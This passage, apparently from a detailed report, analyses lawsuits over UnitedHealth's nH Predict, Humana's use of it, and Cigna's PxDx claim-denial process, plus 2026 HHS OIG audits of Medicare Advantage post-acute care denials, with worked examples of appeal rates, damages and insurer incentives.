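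Infrequent reviews lead to the opposite error. If she is ready to go home on day 15 and the next review is on day 21, the plan pays for six days that Medicare does not cover. An accurate prediction would let the coordinator wait until about day 15 to review her case, which would reduce both false approvals and unnecessary reviews. This is a good reason to use a model for scheduling, but only if the model is accurate for individual patients and coordinators are free to extend a stay when the prediction is wrong.

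Coordinators' decisions about which cases to refer can also affect how many patients are wrongly denied coverage. Suppose 100 patients reach their predicted discharge dates and 40 of them still need daily skilled care. A coordinator with no target extends those 40 stays and refers the other 60 patients to a doctor. A coordinator who has to keep the average stay down might also refer 20 of the 40. If the doctor wrongly agrees to end coverage for one in ten of those 20, two patients lose care they are entitled to, and if the doctor does so for half, ten do. The prediction has then caused wrongful denials through coordinators, even though UnitedHealth says they cannot deny coverage.

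A tool that helps set review dates can influence denials without making them, and careful medical review reduces that influence but may not remove it. Whether nH Predict did so is a question of fact, which could be tested by comparing patients in similar condition who had different predicted stays. If doctors refused the same share of cases at each review, but patients with short predictions were reviewed and lost coverage sooner, the tool influenced denials through the timing of reviews. If the refusal rate rose sharply near the predicted date, the tool was also affecting referrals or the doctors' decisions.

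### The alleged 90% error rate

The most quoted number from the UnitedHealth case is a "90% error rate." Potter explains that this is an overturn rate, the complaint's estimate of the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that UnitedHealth knew both figures.

The 0.2% appeal rate and 90% reversal rate are almost no help in estimating how many denials were wrong. If 0.2% of 100,000 refused patients appeal, that is 200 people, of whom 180 win and 20 lose. Nobody has tested the other 99,800 denials. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. If the 0.2% is instead a share of all members, the appeal rate among refused patients is higher. In a plan that refuses care to 5% of its members, it would be 4%.

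An appeal may include records the plan had not seen, so a reversal doesn't always show that the original denial was a mistake. The Humana plaintiffs allege that over 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or proceedings before administrative law judges, who hear later-stage Medicare appeals. They also allege that Humana pays most claims that reach those judges to stop the appeals from going further, which would make some of the reversals settlements.

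The figures matter more as evidence of the insurer's incentives. Potter cites 2023 data for Medicare Advantage as a whole, in which patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denied requests and won more than 80% of those appeals. At those rates, denying the earlier $10,000 claim has an expected cost of about $1,020, assuming each appeal costs $500 to handle. With a 0.2% appeal rate and a 90% overturn rate, it is $19. If the complaint's 0.2% is right, appeals put practically no pressure on the insurer, however many of its denials were wrong. Federal auditors have since measured the overturn rate for naviHealth's denials directly, which is better evidence than a complaint.

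### What survived in Lokken

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth in *Lokken*. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards override state laws about Medicare Advantage plans. Tunheim considered whether each state claim regulated the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrated the purpose of one. Most of the claims would have required him to decide whether patients should have received more care or whether the clinical decisions were reasonable, and federal standards already govern both.

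Tunheim let two claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a plan's terms, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions. According to the complaint, it did not mention artificial intelligence. Tunheim reasoned that a court could therefore compare what the company wrote with what it did, without deciding what Medicare covers. In June 2025, he refused UnitedHealth permission to seek reconsideration, but clarified that the contract claims extend only to breaches of the document's terms.

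Whether each denial was correct is therefore largely outside the case. Under the surviving theory, a patient has no obvious claim if a physician wrongly denied coverage after an independent review, but might have one if software made the denial, even if Medicare did not cover the stay.

In August 2025 UnitedHealth also tried to narrow the evidence by asking to split discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, into two parts. The first would cover the "threshold factual question" of whether it had used nH Predict in place of medical directors to deny the named plaintiffs' nursing facility care. The company would then ask for judgment without a trial, and the plaintiffs would get evidence about the wider class only if they defeated that request. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused on September 8, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025).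 She found the facts about the individuals and the class too closely connected to separate, and expected a split to cause delay and more disputes. UnitedHealth has since said it offered broader evidence in the first stage than its opponents claim.

Her refusal matters for any claim about the model's influence. A medical director's name on a file is evidence that a doctor made the decision, but it does not show why the file reached the director that day or what pressure the sender was under. To establish those facts, the plaintiffs need evidence about naviHealth's general practices.

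### The March 2026 discovery order

The parties returned to Elkins within months to dispute seven groups of requests. She ruled on them in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated March 9.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claims policies and training | Nursing facility policies and training since January 2017, and documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Records on rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, and requests about compliance with general medical standards |
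| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether naviHealth designed it to supplant doctors' decisions, and the names of those involved | Data, rules, source code and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying the company to address post-acute claims, and any projected savings on them | General figures for value, revenue and profit |
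| Investigations | Government inquiries into the use of AI in post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into other algorithms and AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
| AI review board | Its documents on nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing |
| Staff behind the notices ending coverage | Names beyond those in the named plaintiffs' own cases | Names for the whole proposed class |

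For the last item, UnitedHealth had said a full list would include thousands of current and former employees. The order covers staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

UnitedHealth objected to producing records from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. Elkins wanted them for comparison, because any changes in training, bonuses or denials when the company introduced the tool would be circumstantial evidence of its purpose. She cited a Senate report that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled. The company had more success on rehabilitation hospitals. It supplied a sworn statement that it does not use the tool there, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. It also said its records showed that it had approved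 a rehabilitation stay that one plaintiff, Frank Chester Perry, alleged it had refused.

The documents projecting savings could be the most useful ones for the plaintiffs. UnitedHealth argued that wanting to maximise profit is not bad faith, and Elkins agreed that its overall profits were irrelevant. But a forecast of savings on post-acute claims has to be based on assumptions about where the savings will come from. Better discharge planning can save money without hurting anyone, because patients who have a ramp and a home nurse ready can leave sooner. If the forecast was instead based on more denials, UnitedHealth would find it much harder to describe the tool as a planning aid.

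The staff records are most relevant to the reported 1% target. UnitedHealth had produced evaluation records only for medical directors who handle nursing facility claims, but coordinators help set the review dates and decide which cases to refer. If the coordinators' pay or job security depended on matching the prediction, the tool could have influenced denials even if the doctors' accounts of ignoring it are all accurate.

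Losing the source code is probably a fairly small setback, because an expert needs only the predictions, the review dates and the decisions to find out whether predictions influenced denials. UnitedHealth had offered claims data and a sample of records for the proposed class. It had also offered nH Predict reports, though its wording leaves unclear whether it meant actual patients' reports or templates. The code and training data would matter more for judging whether the predictions were sound, for example whether they were too short because the model had learned from patients who lost coverage early, but the surviving contract claims do not depend on the quality of the predictions.

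UnitedHealth objected that a request for the developers' names rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations. Elkins left the dispute over the tool's role for later. The company's deadline for producing the documents was then moved to April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Discovery material goes to the opposing lawyers, and the public usually sees it only if someone files it in court.

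### Premiums as damages

The plaintiffs must also show what the alleged breach cost them. They mainly argue that members overpaid because they thought clinicians would review claims, and that members would have paid less for a plan in which nH Predict reviewed them. To calculate the difference, the plaintiffs want the bids that UnitedHealthcare submits to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, because the bids contain the calculations behind each plan's premium.

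In response, UnitedHealth asked on August 10, 2026 to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The request came more than a year after the deadline, and UnitedHealth said it had not understood the damages theory until a discussion on April 30. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers replied that the theory was in the original complaint, that they had repeated it in July 2024 and September 2025, and that UnitedHealth had announced the defence in May and then waited three months. They also argued that the delay harmed them. They said they would have investigated what the company told regulators about its claims review if they had known about the defence earlier, because a Minnesota court had held in another insurance case that the doctrine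 does not protect a practice the insurer never disclosed to the agency.

Elkins allowed the defence after a 41-minute hearing on September 1, without a written opinion, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). That lets UnitedHealth argue the point later but doesn't mean it will win. She also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to submit their expert evidence.

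Even without the defence, this measure of damages may do little to change the insurer's incentives. Suppose members would have paid $10 a month less had they known about the tool. Someone enrolled for three years would recover $360, and 100,000 such members would recover $36 million. At the earlier example's saving of $8,200 each, 100,000 denials would save the plan $820 million. Many Medicare Advantage plans also charge no premium of their own, so some members may not have overpaid at all.

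The plaintiffs' alternative is compensation for breaches of the plan's terms, and that could be worth more if it included the cost of the refused care. But to award that cost, a court would probably have to decide whether the plan owed the care, a question the February 2025 ruling was meant to keep out of the case.

Because the sums are so small for each person, much depends on class certification, the court's permission to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. UnitedHealth stated in its answer of September 4, 2026 that the court had not certified a class. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set a deadline of December 31 for the plaintiffs' certification motion and of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may have changed, because Elkins told the parties in September to propose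 new ones. Estates now stand in for at least five of the eight patients in the suit, and two of those estates have joined since February 2026.

### Barrows v. Humana

Humana argued that its members had sued too early. Patients normally have to exhaust Medicare's administrative appeals before suing over a claim that "arises under" the Medicare Act, and the plaintiffs admitted that they had not. In an August 2025 *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky still let most of the case proceed.

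Her main reason was that most of the claims were not about benefits. A claim arises under the Act if the Act is its legal basis or if it is "inextricably intertwined" with a benefits decision. As Jennings read the complaint, the plaintiffs wanted compensation for the premiums they had paid for individual review by medical professionals, which they say they never received. They could prove they had not received this review without showing that any particular denial was wrong. They had brought the contract claims on behalf of everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never asked for care. The one claim that depended on premature denials was brought under North Carolina's unfair competition law.

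Jennings also waived the appeals requirement for any claim subject to it. For the purposes of the motion, she accepted that patients had gone without necessary care while they waited and had suffered medical setbacks that later payment could not fix. She found that appealing would be futile if the allegations were true. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, says Humana denied the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal, and then five more times after a later hospital stay. A patient with a 90% chance of contesting each denial would contest all seven less than half the time.

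The allegation that Humana pays claims to end appeals also mattered. In the federal circuit that includes Kentucky, courts excuse patients from the appeals process only if requiring it would mean no review at all. If the insurer pays whenever a patient gets close to the last stage, no patient completes the process, and no court can examine how the insurer makes its decisions.

On preemption, Jennings followed *Lokken* for the contract and good-faith claims but reached a different result on unjust enrichment, a claim that a defendant has unfairly kept the plaintiff's money. Tunheim had dismissed that claim against UnitedHealth because members based it on payments for care, which Medicare rules govern. Humana's members based their claim partly on premiums for a review service they did not get, and Jennings let it proceed.

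Jennings also let a claim of fraud by omission proceed. Under Kentucky law, the plaintiffs must show that Humana had a duty to disclose an important fact and failed to do so, and that its silence induced them to act and caused them a loss. They say Humana should have told them, before they bought or renewed their plans, that an algorithm would decide coverage without investigating each case. They say they would then have refused the plan or paid less for it. Humana argued that any duty to disclose would come from Medicare law, so federal law should preempt the claim. Jennings disagreed, according to MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025).

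All of this assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as a judge must at that stage. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Humana used the tool to make coverage decisions, which Humana denies. Former naviHealth employees may be important witnesses, and Humana said in May 2026 that it might question them under oath, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026). The plaintiffs' motion for class certification was originally due on June 25, 2026, but they asked for more time. A July *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky concerns a joint request to change the timetable. Humana opposes certification, partly because the class probably includes millions of people.

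### Using a model and misdescribing its use

If the plaintiffs prove their case, UnitedHealth will have to pay because it promised that clinicians would make decisions and used software instead. An insurer that disclosed the software in its plan documents could make the same denials without breaching that promise. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) notes that the court allowed discovery because the dispute was about whether the insurer had followed its contractual promises.

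This reverses the incentive in the earlier example of concealment, where an insurer expected to pay 50 if it disclosed the model's role and 5 if it hid it. Under the contract theory, an insurer pays nothing in court for using a model it disclosed, so disclosure is legally cheaper whenever there is a real chance of getting caught hiding it.

Disclosure may still reduce an insurer's income, since the plaintiffs' damages theory assumes that members would have paid less if they had known. Suppose disclosure would reduce premium income by $10 million a year, and an insurer that stays silent has a 25% chance of having to repay that $10 million. Silence would then cost $2.5 million on average, compared with $10 million for disclosure. The two costs would be equal only if the insurer had to repay four times the overcharge, and ordinary contract damages have no such multiplier. But the Humana plaintiffs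 also seek punitive damages, which fraud claims can support, so the Kentucky ruling could make silence considerably more expensive than the Minnesota one does.

Neither ruling makes an insurer liable for a false denial in itself. CMS can still enforce federal standards against plans, including rules on algorithms, but the patients in these cases cannot use state law to recover for a bad medical decision. An insurer could give doctors more time and authority, which would probably prevent some false denials. It could also keep doctors' review nominal, although Elkins's order makes that riskier because plaintiffs may now get to see the savings forecasts and staff targets behind the denials doctors sign. The cheapest response is to rewrite the plan document. If UnitedHealth's account of nH Predict is accurate, it could truthfully tell members that software helps schedule reviews and that physicians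 make all medical necessity denials. Patients would still not know whether the schedule made them more likely to lose coverage too soon.

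## Cigna's PxDx system and the bulk sign-off of denials

UnitedHealth and Humana say that physicians decided each denial individually. Former employees of Cigna, another large health insurer, say that its doctors signed denials in batches without opening a file, after simple software had picked out the claims. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in California, members of employer health plans argue that such a signature is not a doctor's decision.

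### A list of procedures and diagnoses

A medical bill carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis behind it. In Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") process, software checks the two codes against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each procedure medically necessary. If the pair is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a Cigna medical director for sign-off as a denial. Cigna says the list has more than 200 diagnoses for vitamin D blood tests.

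PxDx sorts claims by a fixed set of steps, so any two claims with the same codes get the same result. Unlike nH Predict, it makes no estimates. In a press release, Cigna (2023) called the software "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The steps are an algorithm by any ordinary definition, though PxDx isn't AI in the sense of a system that learns from data. The label makes little difference to the lawsuit, which is about whether a medical professional made the decision.

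The software calculates no probabilities, so it has no explicit denial threshold, but whoever writes the list still chooses one. Suppose 1,000 patients have a vitamin D test for fatigue, and their records would show that 300 of them needed it. If fatigue is not on the list, Cigna denies all 1,000 claims, including the 300 it owes, which implies a threshold above 0.3. Adding fatigue to the list would make Cigna pay all 1,000. The software cannot tell which patients needed the test, because the codes don't include that information, but a doctor with the records could. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica, which investigated PxDx with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that the claims they received for denial lacked even the patient's race and gender.

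A claim can also fail to match because someone entered a vague or mistaken code. Cigna says the doctor's office can resubmit such a claim with an updated diagnosis and get paid automatically, so PxDx is partly a check on how claims are coded.

ProPublica's main example was Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor whose physician ordered a vitamin D test for bone pain. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objects that the story omits the diagnosis codes on the original bill, and that Medicare and many insurers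 have similar coverage rules. Without those codes, it is unclear whether Cigna's list was too narrow or the bill was badly coded. The refusal on appeal is harder to defend, because by then a doctor had reviewed the case.

### When a denial costs almost nothing

In 2010, Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings, and he helped create the system. He and other former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim on medical grounds used to cost up to a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened it and a medical director then reviewed it. For cheap procedures, Cigna found it less expensive to pay the bill.

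Bulk sign-off can greatly increase what a payer saves by denying a small claim. In a hypothetical case, a test costs $350 and a full review costs $300. An internal Cigna document estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even if all of them won, and each appeal cost another $300 to handle, appeals would add only $32.50 to the average cost of a denial. Compared with paying the claim unread, denying it would save $17.50 after a full review, or $317.50 if the review cost practically nothing. A full review also costs $300 when it ends in approval, so if more than about 5.5% of the fully reviewed claims were valid, the payer would save money by paying them all unread.

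The expense of review had therefore protected patients with small claims, even when their claims were not valid. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was then paying for every such test without looking at the file. An internal presentation estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, although the presentation also warned of "a negative customer experience" and higher out-of-pocket costs.

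Cigna says it does not profit from denials because the savings go to its clients, such as the employers whose plans it administers. That describes self-funded plans, but not plans that Cigna insures itself. Muney was certain that this kind of system had helped insurers' profits, and said it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars."

A reasonable defence of PxDx is that its errors do limited harm. Cigna uses it for about 50 cheap tests and procedures, and only after the patient has had them, so a false denial does not prevent treatment. It leaves the provider or the patient with a bill of a few hundred dollars, and Cigna says doctors in its network should not pass the bill on. If a false denial and a false approval of a $350 claim are about equally harmful, the right denial threshold is 0.5, compared with 0.2 in the earlier example of a $10,000 claim. Refusing a whole category of claims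 that are mostly invalid is much easier to justify for vitamin D tests than for nursing stays. The defence is weaker if patients who receive a surprise bill avoid the next test their doctor recommends.

### The 1.2-second figure

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents, including a spreadsheet with a column headed "PxDx" that listed the number of cases each medical director had handled. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that these cases were denials. One doctor had 121,000, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000, so these three accounted for most of the total.

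At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Doctors submitted the denials in groups, so the average does not mean that a doctor looked at each claim for about a second. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting fifty took about ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. Both speeds are far too fast for reading a medical record, and Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims.

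Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In a later statement, Cigna said that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match and are available to discuss them with the treating doctor, but it did not say how long the directors spend or what they look at.

Most of the statement is about scale. Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials are less than 1% of all its claims. These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials in two months. If those denials were the other 6%, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in that time. If they were also less than 1% of all claims, Cigna handled more than 30 million, or about ten a year for each of the 18 million people it covered.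 At that rate, PxDx denials would total 1.8 million a year while remaining under 1% of all claims.

Neither set of figures shows what share of the denials were wrong. The 94% is the share of claims that matched the list, and it would be just as high if the list wrongly left out some diagnoses. The speed of the sign-off is evidence that the review was nominal, since a doctor who never sees the record has almost no chance of finding a mistake. But the denials would still be correct if the list were correct, however quickly doctors signed them.

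Insurance laws in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. A former official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that some at Cigna thought the programme might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's results would find it hard to comply with state law. Cigna says it largely modelled PxDx on Medicare's procedures. ProPublica reported that Medicare's system automatically stops payment of wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds.

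### Proving that PxDx handled the claim

The first complaint, in July 2023, had two plaintiffs, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley. Smiley had left the case by October. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna said that the insurance claims in the complaint had never gone through PxDx and that one of the original plaintiffs was not a customer. By June 2024, the case had six plaintiffs and a third amended complaint, which replaced most of the state-law claims with ERISA claims.

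In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) again argued that the software had not processed some of the claims, relying on a sworn statement by Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers. According to the company's records, it had refused Kisting-Leung's two ultrasounds because her plan did not cover a related service, and it had closed Christina Thornhill's claim for genetic testing because it never received the medical records it asked for. Amanda Bredlow's claim for fertility treatment had not gone through PxDx either. Kessel stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for these three women.

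In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued on March 31, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explained why the letters mattered. To have standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court, a plaintiff needs an injury that is "fairly traceable" to the challenged conduct. All six plaintiffs could trace an injury to the refusal of their insurance claims, so they had standing to sue for the benefits. Their other two legal claims challenged the use of PxDx, and a plaintiff whose insurance claim never went through PxDx was not injured by its use, even if the refusal was wrong.

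A judge normally takes the complaint as true at this stage, but if a defendant challenges standing with evidence, the plaintiff must produce evidence too. Because the plaintiffs would also have to prove the use of PxDx at trial, Drozd applied the summary judgment standard, under which the three women needed only enough evidence to show a genuine dispute. They had no evidence, though they had alleged that Cigna often hid the software's role and called Kessel's statement speculative. Drozd found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not reviewed their claims.

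Only the insurer knows for certain which software handled a claim. A member sees the denial letter and the explanation of benefits, the form that gives the reason for a refusal, and the insurer writes both. The three women had to answer Cigna's evidence before the court had set a timetable for discovery. If Cigna sends a letter for every PxDx denial, the outcome was probably right, and its records protected it from a lawsuit by people whose claims PxDx had not handled. But if an insurer hid a tool's role, a member with a real grievance would look no different from these three women.

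The letters also created a problem for a fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, who had several spinal injections for a pinched nerve that Cigna refused to pay for. He said he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article in March 2023, but a denial letter from 2016 had mentioned it. Cigna last refused to pay in February 2018, and his plan allowed three years to sue over benefits. Drozd held that, because of the letter, Rentsch could not be excused for missing that deadline or the four-year limit on his California claim. His fiduciary-duty claim survived because ERISA sets separate time limits for such claims. Those limits depend partly on when a member actually knew of the breach, and it was not clear that Rentsch had understood the letter. A member therefore needs the letter to show that the software was involved, but may lose the right to sue if she does not understand its importance in time.

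Most tools would be harder to trace than PxDx, which either handled a claim or did not. Suppose a model decides only which claims a doctor examines closely. The insurer could truthfully swear that a doctor made every denial, and no denial letter would mention the model. Under Drozd's reasoning, a member challenging the model would still have to connect her denial to it. Such a rule on standing is one way that hiding a model's role could protect an insurer from liability, because a member with no evidence may lose her case before she can obtain any.

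### What the judge let proceed

| Plaintiff | Care billed | Claim for the benefit | Fiduciary-duty claim | California claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzanne Kisting-Leung | Two ultrasounds | Dismissed | Dismissed, no standing | Dismissed, no standing |
| Christina Thornhill | Genetic testing for a mole | Dismissed | Dismissed, no standing | Dismissed, no standing |
| Amanda Bredlow | Fertility treatment | Dismissed | Dismissed, no standing | Dismissed, no standing |
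| Randall Rentsch | Spinal injections | Dismissed | Survived | Dismissed, too late |
| Samantha Dababneh | Vitamin D test | Dismissed | Survived | Survived |
| Abdulhussein Abbas | Monitoring after back surgery, and an epidural | Dismissed | Survived | None (lives in Texas) |

The benefit claims failed because no plaintiff had identified plan terms entitling them to payment. Kisting-Leung quoted a Cigna coverage policy under which ultrasounds like hers could be medically necessary. Judge Drozd wrote that such policies are guidelines Cigna uses to decide claims and may differ from the plan. He also found a general promise to pay for "covered health services" too vague.

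The fiduciary-duty claim is about who made the decision. ERISA requires a fiduciary to run a plan in its members' interests and follow the plan's terms. Cigna did not dispute that it was a fiduciary. According to the complaint, the plans stated that a medical director determines medical necessity. Cigna answered that its medical directors did so using PxDx, and that the plans let its procedures vary with the type of service. Even assuming that Cigna deserved considerable deference in interpreting the plans, Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" contradicted their plain language.

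The ruling matters for nominal review because Drozd considered what the doctor allegedly did, not just whether the doctor signed the denial. He has not found that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button or spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, and the plaintiffs still have to prove those allegations.

Dababneh's other surviving claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue businesses for breaking other laws. California allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional with the relevant competence, to refuse care for lack of medical necessity. (The state has since passed a law specifically about AI.) Drozd thought a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the software.

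Cigna argued that ERISA preempted this claim. Drozd agreed that ERISA normally overrides state claims about the handling of benefits, but he applied ERISA's exception for state laws that regulate insurance. To qualify, a law must target insurers and substantially affect how they and their customers share risk. He reasoned that the California rule stops people from buying a cheaper policy in which software determines medical necessity, and that it probably leads insurers to pay more claims. He did not consider a second form of preemption, which bars state claims that add to ERISA's remedies, because Cigna had not raised it. Another insurer could raise it and might win.

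Disclosing the software in the plan documents could answer the contract claims against UnitedHealth, but it would not help with policies under the California rule, because customers cannot waive the requirement for a professional. The rule does not cover most workers with employer coverage, because they are in self-funded plans, which ERISA does not let states regulate as insurance.

### What a $350 claim is worth in court

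A member suing under ERISA can seek the benefit and sometimes her legal fees. She can also seek an injunction or other "appropriate equitable relief", which can include compensation for a loss the fiduciary caused, but she cannot get punitive damages.

Suppose a member's plan wrongly refuses to cover a $350 test, and suing would cost her $10,000. She has an 80% chance of winning and, if she wins, a 50% chance of being awarded her full legal costs. On average she would recover $280 for the test and $4,000 in costs, so she can expect to lose $5,720 by suing. Even if she were certain to win and recover all her costs, she would get only $350, perhaps after years.

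She may not be able to sue. In its motion, Cigna pointed out that federal courts in the western states generally require members to use a plan's internal appeals before they sue for a benefit, and that Dababneh and Rentsch had not said they did. Courts make exceptions, for instance when an appeal would be futile. Otherwise, if Cigna is right that 5% of people with PxDx denials appeal, the other 95% give up their right to sue for the money. The complaint gives a lower appeal rate, about 0.2%, but Cigna notes that this comes from a report on Affordable Care Act policies, which ERISA does not govern.

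A class action makes small claims worth a lawyer's time. If one in ten of the 300,000 denials was wrong, at $350 each, the members affected lost $10.5 million in two months. But finding those members could mean checking 300,000 medical records against the terms of many different plans. The fiduciary-duty claim suits a class much better, because it concerns a process that was the same for everyone, whether or not each denial was correct.

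That convenience would leave the members with a weaker remedy. Drozd held that the plaintiffs could seek an injunction to change how Cigna handles claims, but he did not decide whether they could also recover money under the fiduciary-duty claim. He also noted that members can sometimes have a plan decide their claims again under the right standard. That seems a natural remedy for people who never got a proper review, but the plaintiffs had not asked for it.

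An injunction could still cost Cigna and its clients a lot. If Cigna had to give every mismatch a full review, it would again be cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them, as it was before PxDx. If each denial saved the $135 that Cigna expected to save on the nerve test, 1.8 million denials a year would save about $240 million. Ending them would remove the false denials but add false approvals, since Cigna would pay for many tests that its plans do not cover. A court might instead order a brief look at each record, which would cost less than a full review but catch fewer mistakes.

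### Where the two cases stand

Drozd gave the plaintiffs permission to amend their complaint. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows a notice from the plaintiffs in April 2025 and Cigna's answer in May, but no fourth amended complaint. By August 2025, only Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas remained as plaintiffs, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2025).

The *Minute Order* (2026), which Georgetown lists as an "order of dismissal" dated August 13, 2026, removed only Abbas and his individual claims, by agreement of both sides, and Dababneh and Rentsch continued the case. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed eleven days later, the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class certification by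 October 29, 2026, with the last brief due in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027.

A second proposed class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, began in federal court in Connecticut on November 2, 2023. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) records that Cigna asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it rested on a misleading news article and a misunderstanding of the process. *Snyder* was still in discovery in August 2026. The parties in the two cases use the same search terms for documents, and each Cigna witness testifies once for both. One of the company's two official representatives was due to testify in mid-October. That testimony and the documents should show what a medical director saw on the screen before signing, which ProPublica's spreadsheet and Cigna's public statements cannot.

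## Federal audits of Medicare Advantage denials

The lawsuits over nH Predict and PxDx have not established how many denials were wrong. Federal auditors have come closer because they can require insurers to provide a whole month's decisions or a random sample of case files. In June 2026, HHS OIG published two reports on how often Medicare Advantage insurers deny care after a hospital stay and how often they reverse their denials. An earlier OIG audit provides much better evidence of error than these rates do, because its reviewers examined the case files and judged whether the denials were correct.

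### Requests, denials and appeals in June 2024

Both 2026 reports cover requests made in June 2024 to 19 companies, which together have 86% of all Medicare Advantage members. HHS OIG found that the companies denied 12% of all requests for nursing facility admission, with individual companies' rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and providers appealed 18% of these denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

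For-profit plans denied 13% of nursing requests and nonprofit plans denied 8%, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. LeadingAge, a providers' association that had asked for the investigation, adds that appeals took six days on average and that 17% took ten days or more.

Denials were far more common for the two costlier settings. According to KFF, insurers denied 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals. Patients appealed 31% of the rehabilitation denials, and insurers reversed 43% of those appealed. For long-term care hospitals, patients appealed 36% of denials, and insurers reversed 36% of those appealed. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests of each kind.

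| Per 1,000 requests | Nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Appealed | 22 | 167 | 234 |
| Reversed on appeal | 21 | 72 | 84 |
| Upheld on appeal | 1 | 95 | 150 |
| Never appealed | 98 | 373 | 416 |

Nursing facilities received the most attention because of the 95% overturn rate, but a request for a long-term hospital was four times as likely as a request for a nursing facility to end in a reversed denial. The earlier table of damages multipliers assumed an 18% appeal rate for these hospitals. The correct rate is 36%, which lowers their multiplier from 15.4 to 7.7.

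The three largest insurers raise the overall denial rates. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health's Aetna each denied between 71% and 80% of long-term hospital requests and between 51% and 66% of rehabilitation requests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*. The other 16 companies averaged 42% and 41%, respectively. This difference probably explains why *OIG Report Highlights Concerns With IRF Denials, Overturns by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Dehoff, 2026) gives an average rehabilitation denial rate of 43%, while KFF gives 54%. Counting each company equally produces an average of about 43%, while 54% is the share of all requests that were denied, and most requests went to the three largest insurers.

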